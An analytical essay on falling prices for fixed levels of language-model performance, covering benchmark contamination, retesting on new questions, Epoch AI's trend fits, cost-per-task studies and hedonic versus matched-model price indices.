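A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. MMLU has been online since 2020, and developers train on text from the internet, so contamination can easily happen by accident. A developer can also add the questions deliberately, or train on many imitations of them instead. Epoch AI's impression is that training guided by knowledge of the tests has become more common since 2024.

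Contamination biases a price comparison if it helps the later, cheaper model more than the earlier one. There is reason to suspect that it does, because copies of a public test accumulate over time and newer small models train on far more text. If so, the price of matching GPT-3.5's real ability fell by less than the charts show.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reported that a search for 513 MMLU questions found 13.8% of them contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored ten points more than GPT-3.5, so it would still lead if its score were reduced by 5.4 points, and contamination may have raised GPT-3.5's score too. The results for single subjects are much less reliable, since the reported 66.7% for philosophy appears to mean six questions out of nine.

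The same study reworded 100 questions so that they referred to their subject indirectly, and the accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average. Some of that drop may reflect harder wording.

Deliberate contamination can have a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three copies of six tests, mixed with ordinary examples. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar number of clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so contamination produced some of the gain from good training with less training, but not all of it.

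### Retesting on new questions

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (May 2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Scale AI, a company that produces training data, paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and kept the new set, called GSM1k, private.

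The researchers took care to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. They asked writers for problems with a given number of steps and discarded some so that the answers had similar sizes. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

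The table shows the percentage of problems solved by some models used in price comparisons. The standard prompt included five solved examples from GSM8k, and the alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format.

| Model | Old problems, standard prompt | New problems, standard prompt | Old problems, alternative prompt | New problems, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
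| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.7 |

With the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B scored almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the old problems but six points lower on the new ones. Phi-3-mini's lead of nearly three points on the old problems disappeared on the new ones. The larger companies' cheap models did better. Claude 3 Haiku lost less than a point, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gained almost four.

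With the alternative prompt, Llama 3 8B scored less than a point behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on the new problems, and Phi-3-mini scored four points ahead. At least some of the apparent inflation in the small open-weight models' scores therefore depended on the prompt. The study does not show that small models had only memorised the answers, and Zhang, Da and colleagues stressed that even the worst-affected models solved many new problems.

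They also doubted that contamination explained all of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to show larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores could produce a similar drop without any leak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the results support concern about exposure to the test but do not distinguish it from every other explanation.

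More recent evidence is less ambiguous. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open-weight models a test question and let them continue writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, 80% of GSM8k and 7% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of the other two.

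When the researchers counted every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions unaided. ERNIE's GSM8k score fell from 91 to 17, which almost certainly understates its ability in arithmetic. Still, contamination differs so much between models that applying the same discount to all of them would not correct a chart.

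The closest equivalent to the arithmetic study for MMLU is Microsoft's *MMLU-CF*, from December 2024. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected new multiple-choice questions from the web, reworded them, shuffled the answers and kept half of the set secret. Every well-known model scored much lower on this set than on MMLU.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 58.2 | 13.2 |
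| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 57.1 | 11.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.9 | 57.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7 | 64.8 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.8 | 65.5 | 16.3 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to harder questions and the absence of contamination, but difficulty probably accounts for most of the drop. They chose harder questions than MMLU's, and in half of them they replaced one answer with "None of the other choices". That replacement alone lowered the scores of the three models they checked by about 4.6 points, while rewording and shuffling together lowered them by only 1.9 to 2.5.

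The drops were similar, which matters more for price comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 7.3 points on the old test and by 6.6 on the new one. GPT-4o mini's lead shrank from 10.4 to 7.3, which suggests its old score was slightly inflated, but it remained clearly ahead. Contamination therefore does not seem to explain the cheap models' advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, the 2022 model itself, in January 2024, so no one outside the company can repeat the check on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo has to serve as a substitute.

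### Saturation and errors in MMLU

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. By mid-2024 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the questions from 0 to 9, and it rated nearly a third of them below 4.

The practical maximum score is also below 100%, because some questions are faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct answer. Among the virology questions they checked, the figure was 57%.

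Neither problem much affects the comparison with GPT-3.5, because its score of 64.8 is well below the top of the scale. They matter more at GPT-4's level. At the end of 2024, the cheapest model in Epoch AI's table with a score of at least 86 cost 2.19 dollars, and the cheapest with at least 87 cost 3.50. Requiring one more point, on a test with crowded scores and faulty questions, raised the price by 60%. Zhu's wider audit found signs consistent with contamination in six of the nine tests it could check.

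### Where small models fall short at equal scores

Two models with the same score can still behave differently. Gemma 2 9B, which cost 13 cents in 2024, scored 71.3 on MMLU, almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MMLU-CF it was 4.5 points behind when the prompt included five solved examples. Without the examples it scored 32%, not far above guessing, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57%. Part of this drop may come from answers in a format the marking program could not read. The smaller Gemma 2 2B also dropped, from 43.9% to 30.5%. But Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, so the weakness seems specific to the smaller Gemma 2 models.

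Small models have a more general weakness in recalling rare facts. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, so a small model has less room for facts that appear only a few times in the training text. OpenAI's SimpleQA test, released in October 2024, consists of short questions about such facts. Phi 4, the 12-cent model that beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, scored about 85% on MMLU but only 3% on SimpleQA, according to Microsoft's technical report. GPT-4o scored 88% and 39%.

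OpenAI's published results from April 2025 show a similar split between GPT-4.1 mini, at a blended price of 70 cents, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 4.38 dollars. The cheaper model scored about two points higher on MMLU in English but about three points lower on a version translated into 14 other languages. On SimpleQA it scored 17% to GPT-4o's 39%. Customers who rely on the model's own knowledge will notice this gap in recall, though those who supply the relevant documents may not.

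The evidence on long inputs is more mixed. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words, so that a model could not find it by matching phrases. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, and GPT-4o mini's fell to less than half its score on short texts. But GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own long-input test, so a newer small model can overcome this weakness.

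Small models have a clear advantage over the models of 2022 in how much text they can handle at once. Text-davinci-003 could handle only about 4,000 tokens, including its answer. According to Artificial Analysis, the median limit for leading models rose from 4,000 tokens in the third quarter of 2023 to 128,000 a year later.

*One Ruler to Measure Them All* (Kim et al., 2025) tested models in 26 languages and found that the performance gap between widely used languages and those with little training text grew as the input got longer. A small model that matches an older one on English multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor replacement for it on long documents in, say, Swahili.

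### What blind votes add

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide evidence that does not depend on a fixed set of questions. The voters wrote their own questions, so a model could not have memorised the answers to any that were new.

The cheap models of 2024 did well on this measure. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B has an Arena rating of 1,211, compared with 1,106 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,186 for the first GPT-4. These gaps mean that voters would prefer the 7-cent model to GPT-3.5 Turbo about 65% of the time and to GPT-4 about 54% of the time. Llama 3 8B was rated 46 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it had fallen behind that model on the new arithmetic problems with the standard prompt. The table has no Arena rating for text-davinci-003, so the comparison again uses its successor, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

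The votes reflect which replies people prefer, and people can prefer a confident, well-laid-out answer that is wrong. GPT-4o mini's high rating came partly from presentation. When the Arena's researchers adjusted the ratings for length and formatting in August 2024, it dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Companies can also raise their Arena ratings by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, which will be high partly by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Arena before it released Llama 4.

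The typical voter asks a fairly short question and judges the reply within a minute or two. These votes are good evidence that Flash-8B was a pleasant chatbot by the standards of early 2023. They are little help in judging whether it could replace GPT-4 for a firm that needs the right figure from each of ten thousand contracts, because voters would rarely check a figure against its source.

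## How fast does the price of a fixed level of performance fall?

Published estimates of how fast the price falls range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest figures come from series less than a year long, and the lowest from scores that were already cheap to reach. Most of the broad averages lie between about 5-fold and 50-fold. The choice of estimate matters for planning, because a job that costs 1,000 dollars now would cost 40 dollars in two years if prices fell 5-fold a year, but 40 cents if they fell 50-fold.

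### How Epoch AI fits its line

Cottier, Snodin, Owen and Adamczewski published the most quoted rates of price decline in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a short study for Epoch AI (March 2025). Whenever a model beat all earlier ones on a test, they used its score as a threshold. For each threshold, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the record-low prices for reaching it, then converted the slope into the factor by which the price fell each year. A constant percentage fall fitted the data much better than a constant fall in dollars.

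GPT-4's 33% score on GPQA Diamond provides an example with real prices. Epoch AI's table lists the six models in this series, and the fitted price is the height of the fitted line on each date.

| Model | Date in the table | Score | Price (dollars per million tokens) | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33 | 37.50 | 53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 50 | 15.00 | 4.68 |
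| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 36 | 6.00 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | 33 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 39 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 53 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The first and last prices are 21 months apart, so there are two ways to get a yearly factor:

from the actual prices: (37.50 / 0.12)^(12/21) ≈ 27

from the fitted prices: (53.03 / 0.08)^(12/21) ≈ 41

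Epoch AI rounds the fitted rate to 40-fold. The fitted rate is faster than the endpoint rate because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Prices stayed fairly high for almost a year, dropped 46-fold in under eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, and then hardly moved until December. A straight line cannot follow this path, so it is too low by a factor of four in February 2024 and too high by a factor of five in May.

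Fitting a line can also give a slower rate than the endpoints do. The price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell 286-fold over 22 months, or about 22-fold a year, but the fitted line gives only about 16-fold. The tenfold price cut came so early in the series that the line starts at 10 dollars, half of what customers paid in November 2022.

The GPQA Diamond series dates the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash to May 2024, but that price took effect in August. Correcting the date would raise the fitted rate of decline to between 45- and 50-fold. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral NeMo, two open-weight models from that summer, would take Flash's place, so more of the low prices would come late in the series.

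### From 9-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI repeated the procedure on six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, Chatbot Arena and two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and MATH level 5. Across the 21 performance thresholds in its table, the median price decline was 50-fold a year, with a range from 9-fold to 900-fold.

The rates follow a clear pattern when the thresholds are grouped by when a model first reached them. The yearly factors below are calculated from the fitted prices in Epoch AI's table.

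| Threshold first reached | Number of thresholds | Length of series (months) | Median yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to November 2022 | 2 | 22 to 34 | 14 | 12 to 16 |
| March to June 2023 | 9 | 16 to 23 | 18 | 9 to 75 |
| November 2023 | 5 | 11 to 15 | 160 | 36 to 245 |
| May to June 2024 | 5 | 7 to 9 | about 700 | 180 to 900 |

Every rate above 250-fold per year is for a performance level that a model first reached in May or June 2024, and each is based on only seven to nine months of prices. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The price of that performance fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, a factor of about 62, and the 900-fold rate extrapolates that fall to a full year.

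Much of that fall depends on one model, Phi 4, which cost 12 cents. Before it appeared, the cheapest model to reach 53% was Gemini 1.5 Pro at 2.19 dollars, 18 times as much. Phi 4 exactly matched GPT-4o's score, but its very poor recall of rare facts suggests that many customers would not have accepted it as a substitute. Without Phi 4, the series ends a few weeks later with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the fitted rate drops from 900-fold a year to about 150-fold, which is still very fast.

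When Epoch AI refitted the lines using only prices from January 2024 onward, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Rates generally increased even for thresholds that models had reached earlier, so Epoch AI concluded that price declines had recently accelerated. It was less sure that the fastest declines would last.

The price decline did not speed up in every case. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, using only prices from 2024 onward lowers the estimated rate from 40-fold to about 25-fold a year, because most of the remaining fall happened within the first few weeks and the price then levelled off. Trend lines fitted to so few prices depend heavily on the timing of one or two releases. Epoch AI's rates for 2024 are therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though they are good evidence that prices fell unusually fast that year.

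### The price of a whole test run

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, so Gundlach and colleagues, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated the cost of running each model on an entire test. They multiplied the number of tokens models had used in Epoch AI's test runs by the lowest prices posted on archived Artificial Analysis pages. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. The study first came out in November 2025, and the figures here are from the March 2026 revision.

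The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (a mathematics competition for strong American school students) and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The GPQA Diamond data included 138 prices for 93 models, far more than any of Epoch AI's series, while the SWE-bench Verified data included only 21 prices for 19 models.

With that many models there is no need to choose a threshold. A regression can use models with different scores and adjust for the differences:

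log(price of one run) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time + error

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that scores 50% has one right answer for every wrong one, a model at 75% has three, and a model at 90% has nine. In the equation, the step from 50% to 75% is therefore as large as the step from 75% to 90%. This makes sense because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

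The coefficient β1 measures how much more a higher score costs at a given time, and β2 measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. If time is in years and the logarithms are natural, a β2 of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The main results use only models that were on the price-performance frontier when their prices were recorded. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a cost-conscious buyer would normally choose among these models. The intervals in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

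| Test | Frontier models, yearly factor | 90% interval | All models, yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Prices clearly fell for science questions and mathematics. For software repair, the interval includes factors below 1, so the price may have risen. Programming is one of the main things people buy these models for, but the evidence on it is thin.

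The average combines very different rates at different score levels. The researchers divided the models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest models in each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They could not fit a good line to the band from 40% to 60%, where the price dropped suddenly. The price of open-weight models in that band did not drop in this way, and the researchers suspected that competition between sellers had caused the sudden drop.

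An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues showed that the choice of method alone can change the estimated fall in prices by a factor of three to four. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that prices fell more slowly among open-weight models than among all models. When they followed the record-low price among open-weight models in each score band, prices fell between 7-fold and 28-fold a year, with an average of about 12-fold. A regression on all open-weight models scoring between 40% and 70% gave a fall of only 3-fold to 4-fold a year, even though the models came from the same tracker and the prices from the same few months of 2025.

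They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. A blended price with three parts input to one part output therefore falls faster than a plain average of the two, and faster than the price a user who mainly generates long texts would have paid.

### The price of a correct answer

Even the price of a test run leaves out something that a buyer cares about, which is how many of the answers are usable. Erol and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called the cost of pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

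cost of pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost of pass of 2 cents. One that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten has a cost of pass of about 11 cents, so the less reliable model is cheaper to use, provided the user can recognise a correct answer. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost of pass, however little each attempt costs.

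Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol and colleagues found declines of 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold on the 2024 AIME. Both tests are competition mathematics, so even one method applied to one subject can produce rates that differ more than sevenfold. The AIME figure is also much lower than the 11.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimated on their mock version. Some of the difference may be because Erol and colleagues published in April 2025, before the cheaper reasoning models that came out later that year.

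### Programming tasks and the choice of line

WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual programming tasks in which a model has to build small machine-learning systems. The model gets five attempts at each task and can learn from the results. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score on WeirdML halved about every two months, which is about a 64-fold fall per year.

This rate depends on how one fits the line. Ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and attributes all the scatter to the costs, gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or a 33-fold fall per year. Treating the costs as exact and the dates as scattered gives 1.67 months, or a 146-fold fall per year. The headline figure of two months comes from a compromise that allows for scatter in both.

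The problem is worse for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, because its records go back only about a year. The same three ways of fitting a line give halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold a year. The last figure is not credible as a market rate, because such a short, scattered series provides little information about the yearly pace.

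The WeirdML costs also include some backdated prices. The tests took place in the summer of 2025, and each model's price at that time was applied to its original release date. On these tasks, GPT-4's score, dated June 2023, cost about 60 cents per task, while Llama 3.3 70B could match it for 0.14 cents, a fall of about 430-fold. That is 57-fold a year if the period ends with Llama's release in December 2024, or 21-fold a year if it ends in June 2025, when that price was certainly available. The backdating hardly matters for most models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because companies rarely change the price of an existing version.

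*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), an article by CatalystNeuro, a firm that builds software for neuroscience data, gives a more recent example. It uses Artificial Analysis's general index, which gives a third of its weight to tasks that take a model many steps. A score that cost 1.22 dollars per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The article puts the fall over the previous twelve months at about 30-fold, far below the more than 3,000-fold a year that squaring 56 would give.

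The firm was using models to check about 10,000 scientific papers for signs of data reused from a particular archive. In August, checking all of them cost a little over 100 dollars with a model as capable as the leading ones of that spring. The same work would have cost several thousand dollars in March, and the firm could have afforded to check only a sample.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

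Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with more data and a different measure, cost per question, which let it include the reasoning models it had left out in 2025. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average, that cost fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53^4) remains after a year, a fall of about 13-fold.

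The detailed data begin in 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) add that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. If so, the 13-fold average is close to the tenfold rate Appenzeller estimated for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), although the two used different tests and units of cost.

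The rate varied by subject. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on game puzzles (7-fold to 10-fold a year) and 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics problems (16-fold to 19-fold a year). The fall was also uneven over time. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

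Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), a post on an economics blog, gives this as an example of the trend of a 13-fold fall per year. But at that rate, the price would fall only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the fall in this example is about 15 times as large as the trend would produce.

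OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna on 30 July 2026 probably explains part of this. The stated interval of just under 18 months runs from 31 January 2025 to the price cut, rather than to Luna's announcement in June. At the price first announced, a question would have cost about 0.2 cents, and the price would have fallen about 145-fold.

The starting date is also doubtful. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities lists its release as 16 April. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January, so either the name or the date in the summary seems to be wrong. The 725-fold fall works out to about 80-fold a year with the January date and nearly 170-fold with the April date. The 13-fold average is based on many scores and five tests, so one mistaken date would barely affect it.

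Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium for it, until competitors catch up and cheaper methods spread.

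### Comparison with other technologies

Emberson and Roodman also compared the trend with the price histories of older technologies. Roodman and Bye report that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity.

These multiples compare rates on a logarithmic scale, so "four times faster" means that DNA sequencing took four years to become 13 times cheaper, while AI took one year. The yearly rates below follow from the published multiples.

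| Technology | Years needed for a 13-fold fall | Yearly factor | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 1 | 13 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 1.15 | 13% |
| Electricity | 54 | 1.05 | 5% |

According to TechSpot's article, battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. That is 1.15-fold a year, the same as the battery row in the table.

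AI's lead over the other technologies would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. At 5-fold a year, the low end of the MIT group's range, the price of AI would still fall two and a half times as fast as that of DNA sequencing on the same logarithmic scale. But the AI data cover three years in detail, while the computing series ends in 2001 after about six decades and the electricity series ends in 1973 after a century. A fair test of whether AI is exceptional would compare it with the fastest three years of each older technology, and AI's lead might then shrink considerably.

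The goods are also less comparable than they appear in the table. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 1973 as in 1900, but two models that both score 75% on GPQA Diamond may differ a great deal in what else they can do. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and that their figures should not be read as exact.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies agree that the price of a fixed score is falling quickly, but they put a price on different things over different periods.

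| Estimate | What is priced | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A million tokens | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | A million tokens | Models released up to mid-2025 | 3 to 4 by regression, 7 to 28 by score band |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 revision | One run of a test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12, or 1.7 to 31 by score band |
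| Erol and colleagues | One correct answer | Up to early 2025 | 3 and 25 |
| WeirdML | One programming task | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 33 to 146 |
| Emberson and Roodman | One test question | 2023 to 2026 | 13 on average |

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall in price than Epoch AI did in 2025. They attributed the difference to counting the tokens that each model used, studying a later period and including many more models.

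Counting the tokens a model uses matters most for reasoning models, which can be expensive to run even when the price per token is low. Epoch AI's 2025 study left reasoning models out, so token counts explain less of the gap with that study than one might expect. Epoch AI also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the tests and found similar declines. The largest difference was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the token price fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. Even if the study's median decline of 50-fold a year were halved, it would still be well above the MIT group's range. The choice between measuring price per token and price per task became much more important in 2025 and 2026, when nearly all the leading models were reasoning models.

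The difference in periods is a weaker explanation for the gap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their data may have missed unusually rapid change early in the market. But Epoch AI's slowest price declines come from series that began in 2021, 2022 and early 2023, and its fastest come from series that began in mid-2024, within the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. The period could still explain part of the gap if prices fell more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, because Epoch AI's data end in February 2025.

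The number of models, and especially how they were chosen, probably matters more. Each of Epoch AI's lines is fitted to four to nine record-low prices, while the MIT group's GPQA Diamond estimate uses 53 prices from the frontier. Record lows can only go down, so a line fitted to them always shows a fall, whereas a regression on all models can show a price rise and very nearly did for software repair. Within the MIT study, keeping only frontier models raised the estimated factor by which prices fall each year from 3.8 to 5.3 on GPQA Diamond and from 7.0 to 11.7 on the mock AIME.

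Selection of this kind can be reasonable. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets the record-low price, so the rate estimated from all models understates how fast their price falls. A firm that stays with one supplier, or needs qualities that the test does not measure, will see a smaller fall.

The starting point of each series may have the largest influence on the measured rate of decline. Epoch AI begins each series with the first model to reach the score. That model's developer had usually built it to be as capable as possible, with little regard for cost, and it had no competitors at that level. Developers of later models only have to match a score already shown to be achievable, and they can concentrate on making their models small and cheap. The first price is therefore unusually high, and the series begins with a steep drop.

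GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception. It set new records on some tests, but OpenAI had already cut its price to a tenth of its predecessor's, so the price series that begin with it don't start from an expensive model. On MMLU, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena, prices in those series fall only 9-fold to 10-fold a year, the three slowest rates in Epoch AI's table. On the same three tests, prices in the series that begin with GPT-4, at 37.50 dollars, fall 16-fold, 37-fold and 75-fold a year.

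We can estimate the size of this effect from the slowdown that Emberson and Roodman measured. Suppose the quarterly price drop shrinks steadily, on the logarithmic scale, from 66% at the start to 32% after two years. The price of a newly reached score would then fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. A researcher with both years of data would report a fall of about 19-fold a year, while one with only the first seven months of data from the same market would report about 50-fold a year.

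This also fits the MIT group's score bands. The price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, which models had reached only recently, fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest scores, which cheap models had long been able to reach, fell just 1.7-fold a year. But age can't explain everything, because 50-fold a year for young series is still far below the 180-fold to 900-fold that Epoch AI found for thresholds first reached in mid-2024. The rest probably reflects an unusual number of price cuts and new small models in the second half of that year, and the error in fitting lines to only a few points.

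## Why do statistical price indices show a slower fall?

Economists who measure inflation try to track whole markets, and they estimate much slower price falls for AI than threshold charts show. Zhu calculated two standard price indices for January 2025 to July 2026, which fell by 7% and 40% a year. Emberson and Roodman estimated a 13-fold yearly drop, which is a fall of 92%.

A price index tracks the prices of a group of products over time as a single number, as a consumer price index does for household goods. Statistical agencies use it to work out how much of a rise in spending comes from higher prices and how much from people getting more or better goods. An index for that purpose has to cover the whole market, whereas a threshold chart tracks only the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

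### One newcomer, three results

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens in January and still costs $10 in February, when an equally good new model goes on sale for $1.

A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both of the months being compared. If an old model stays at 10 dollars and a new one launches in February at 1 dollar, the February index includes only the old model and records no fall. The new model joins the comparison in March, but its price hasn't changed since February, so the index never captures the tenfold price gap between the two models.

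The threshold method compares the cheapest adequate model in each month. The price goes from 10 dollars to 1, a tenfold fall.

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what a given quality costs each month across all the models on sale. These two models are equally good, so the regression has no quality difference to adjust for and simply compares average prices. It averages the logarithms of the prices, which gives the geometric mean:

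January: 10 dollars

February: √(10 × 1) ≈ 3.16 dollars

The hedonic index therefore falls about 3.2-fold, or 68%. If the seller withdraws the old model in March, the average drops to 1 dollar and the index shows the full tenfold fall, although neither seller changed its price. If the index instead weights models by traffic and the new model takes 90% of it in February, the average is about 1.26 dollars, an eightfold fall.

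A matched-model index works well when sellers respond to a better rival by cutting their old prices. If the old model's price had dropped to 1 dollar, the index would have recorded the whole fall. The index can miss much of the fall when sellers stop cutting old prices, as happened with computer chips. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) compared the official US producer price index for microprocessors with a hedonic index. The official index kept pace until 2004, but from 2008 to 2013 the hedonic index fell 43% a year and the official one only 8%. A later version of the paper (2017) attributed the gap to the official index's matched-model method. Intel had become much less likely to change a chip's posted price after launch.

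AI developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Even OpenAI's tenfold price cut of March 2023 came as a new model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a matched-model index would have missed it. Official statistics may also miss such cuts, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method, without hedonic adjustment, to price software in its consumer price index.

### Zhu's two indices

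Zhu joined 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores. Many of the models had no scores, so the hedonic regression uses 6,158 monthly prices for 500 models:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability across models in the same month. The month effects form the index, which shows how the price of a given capability changes over time. Zhu re-estimates the regression over successive 13-month windows because the premium for capability shrank during the period.

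The results are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of the price. A fall of x in logs is an ordinary fall of 1 − e^(−x):

matched-model index: 1 − e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.07, or 7% a year

hedonic index: 1 − e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.40, or 40% a year

The hedonic index's central estimate is that the price of a given capability fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89, which corresponds to a fall of between 10% and 59% a year.

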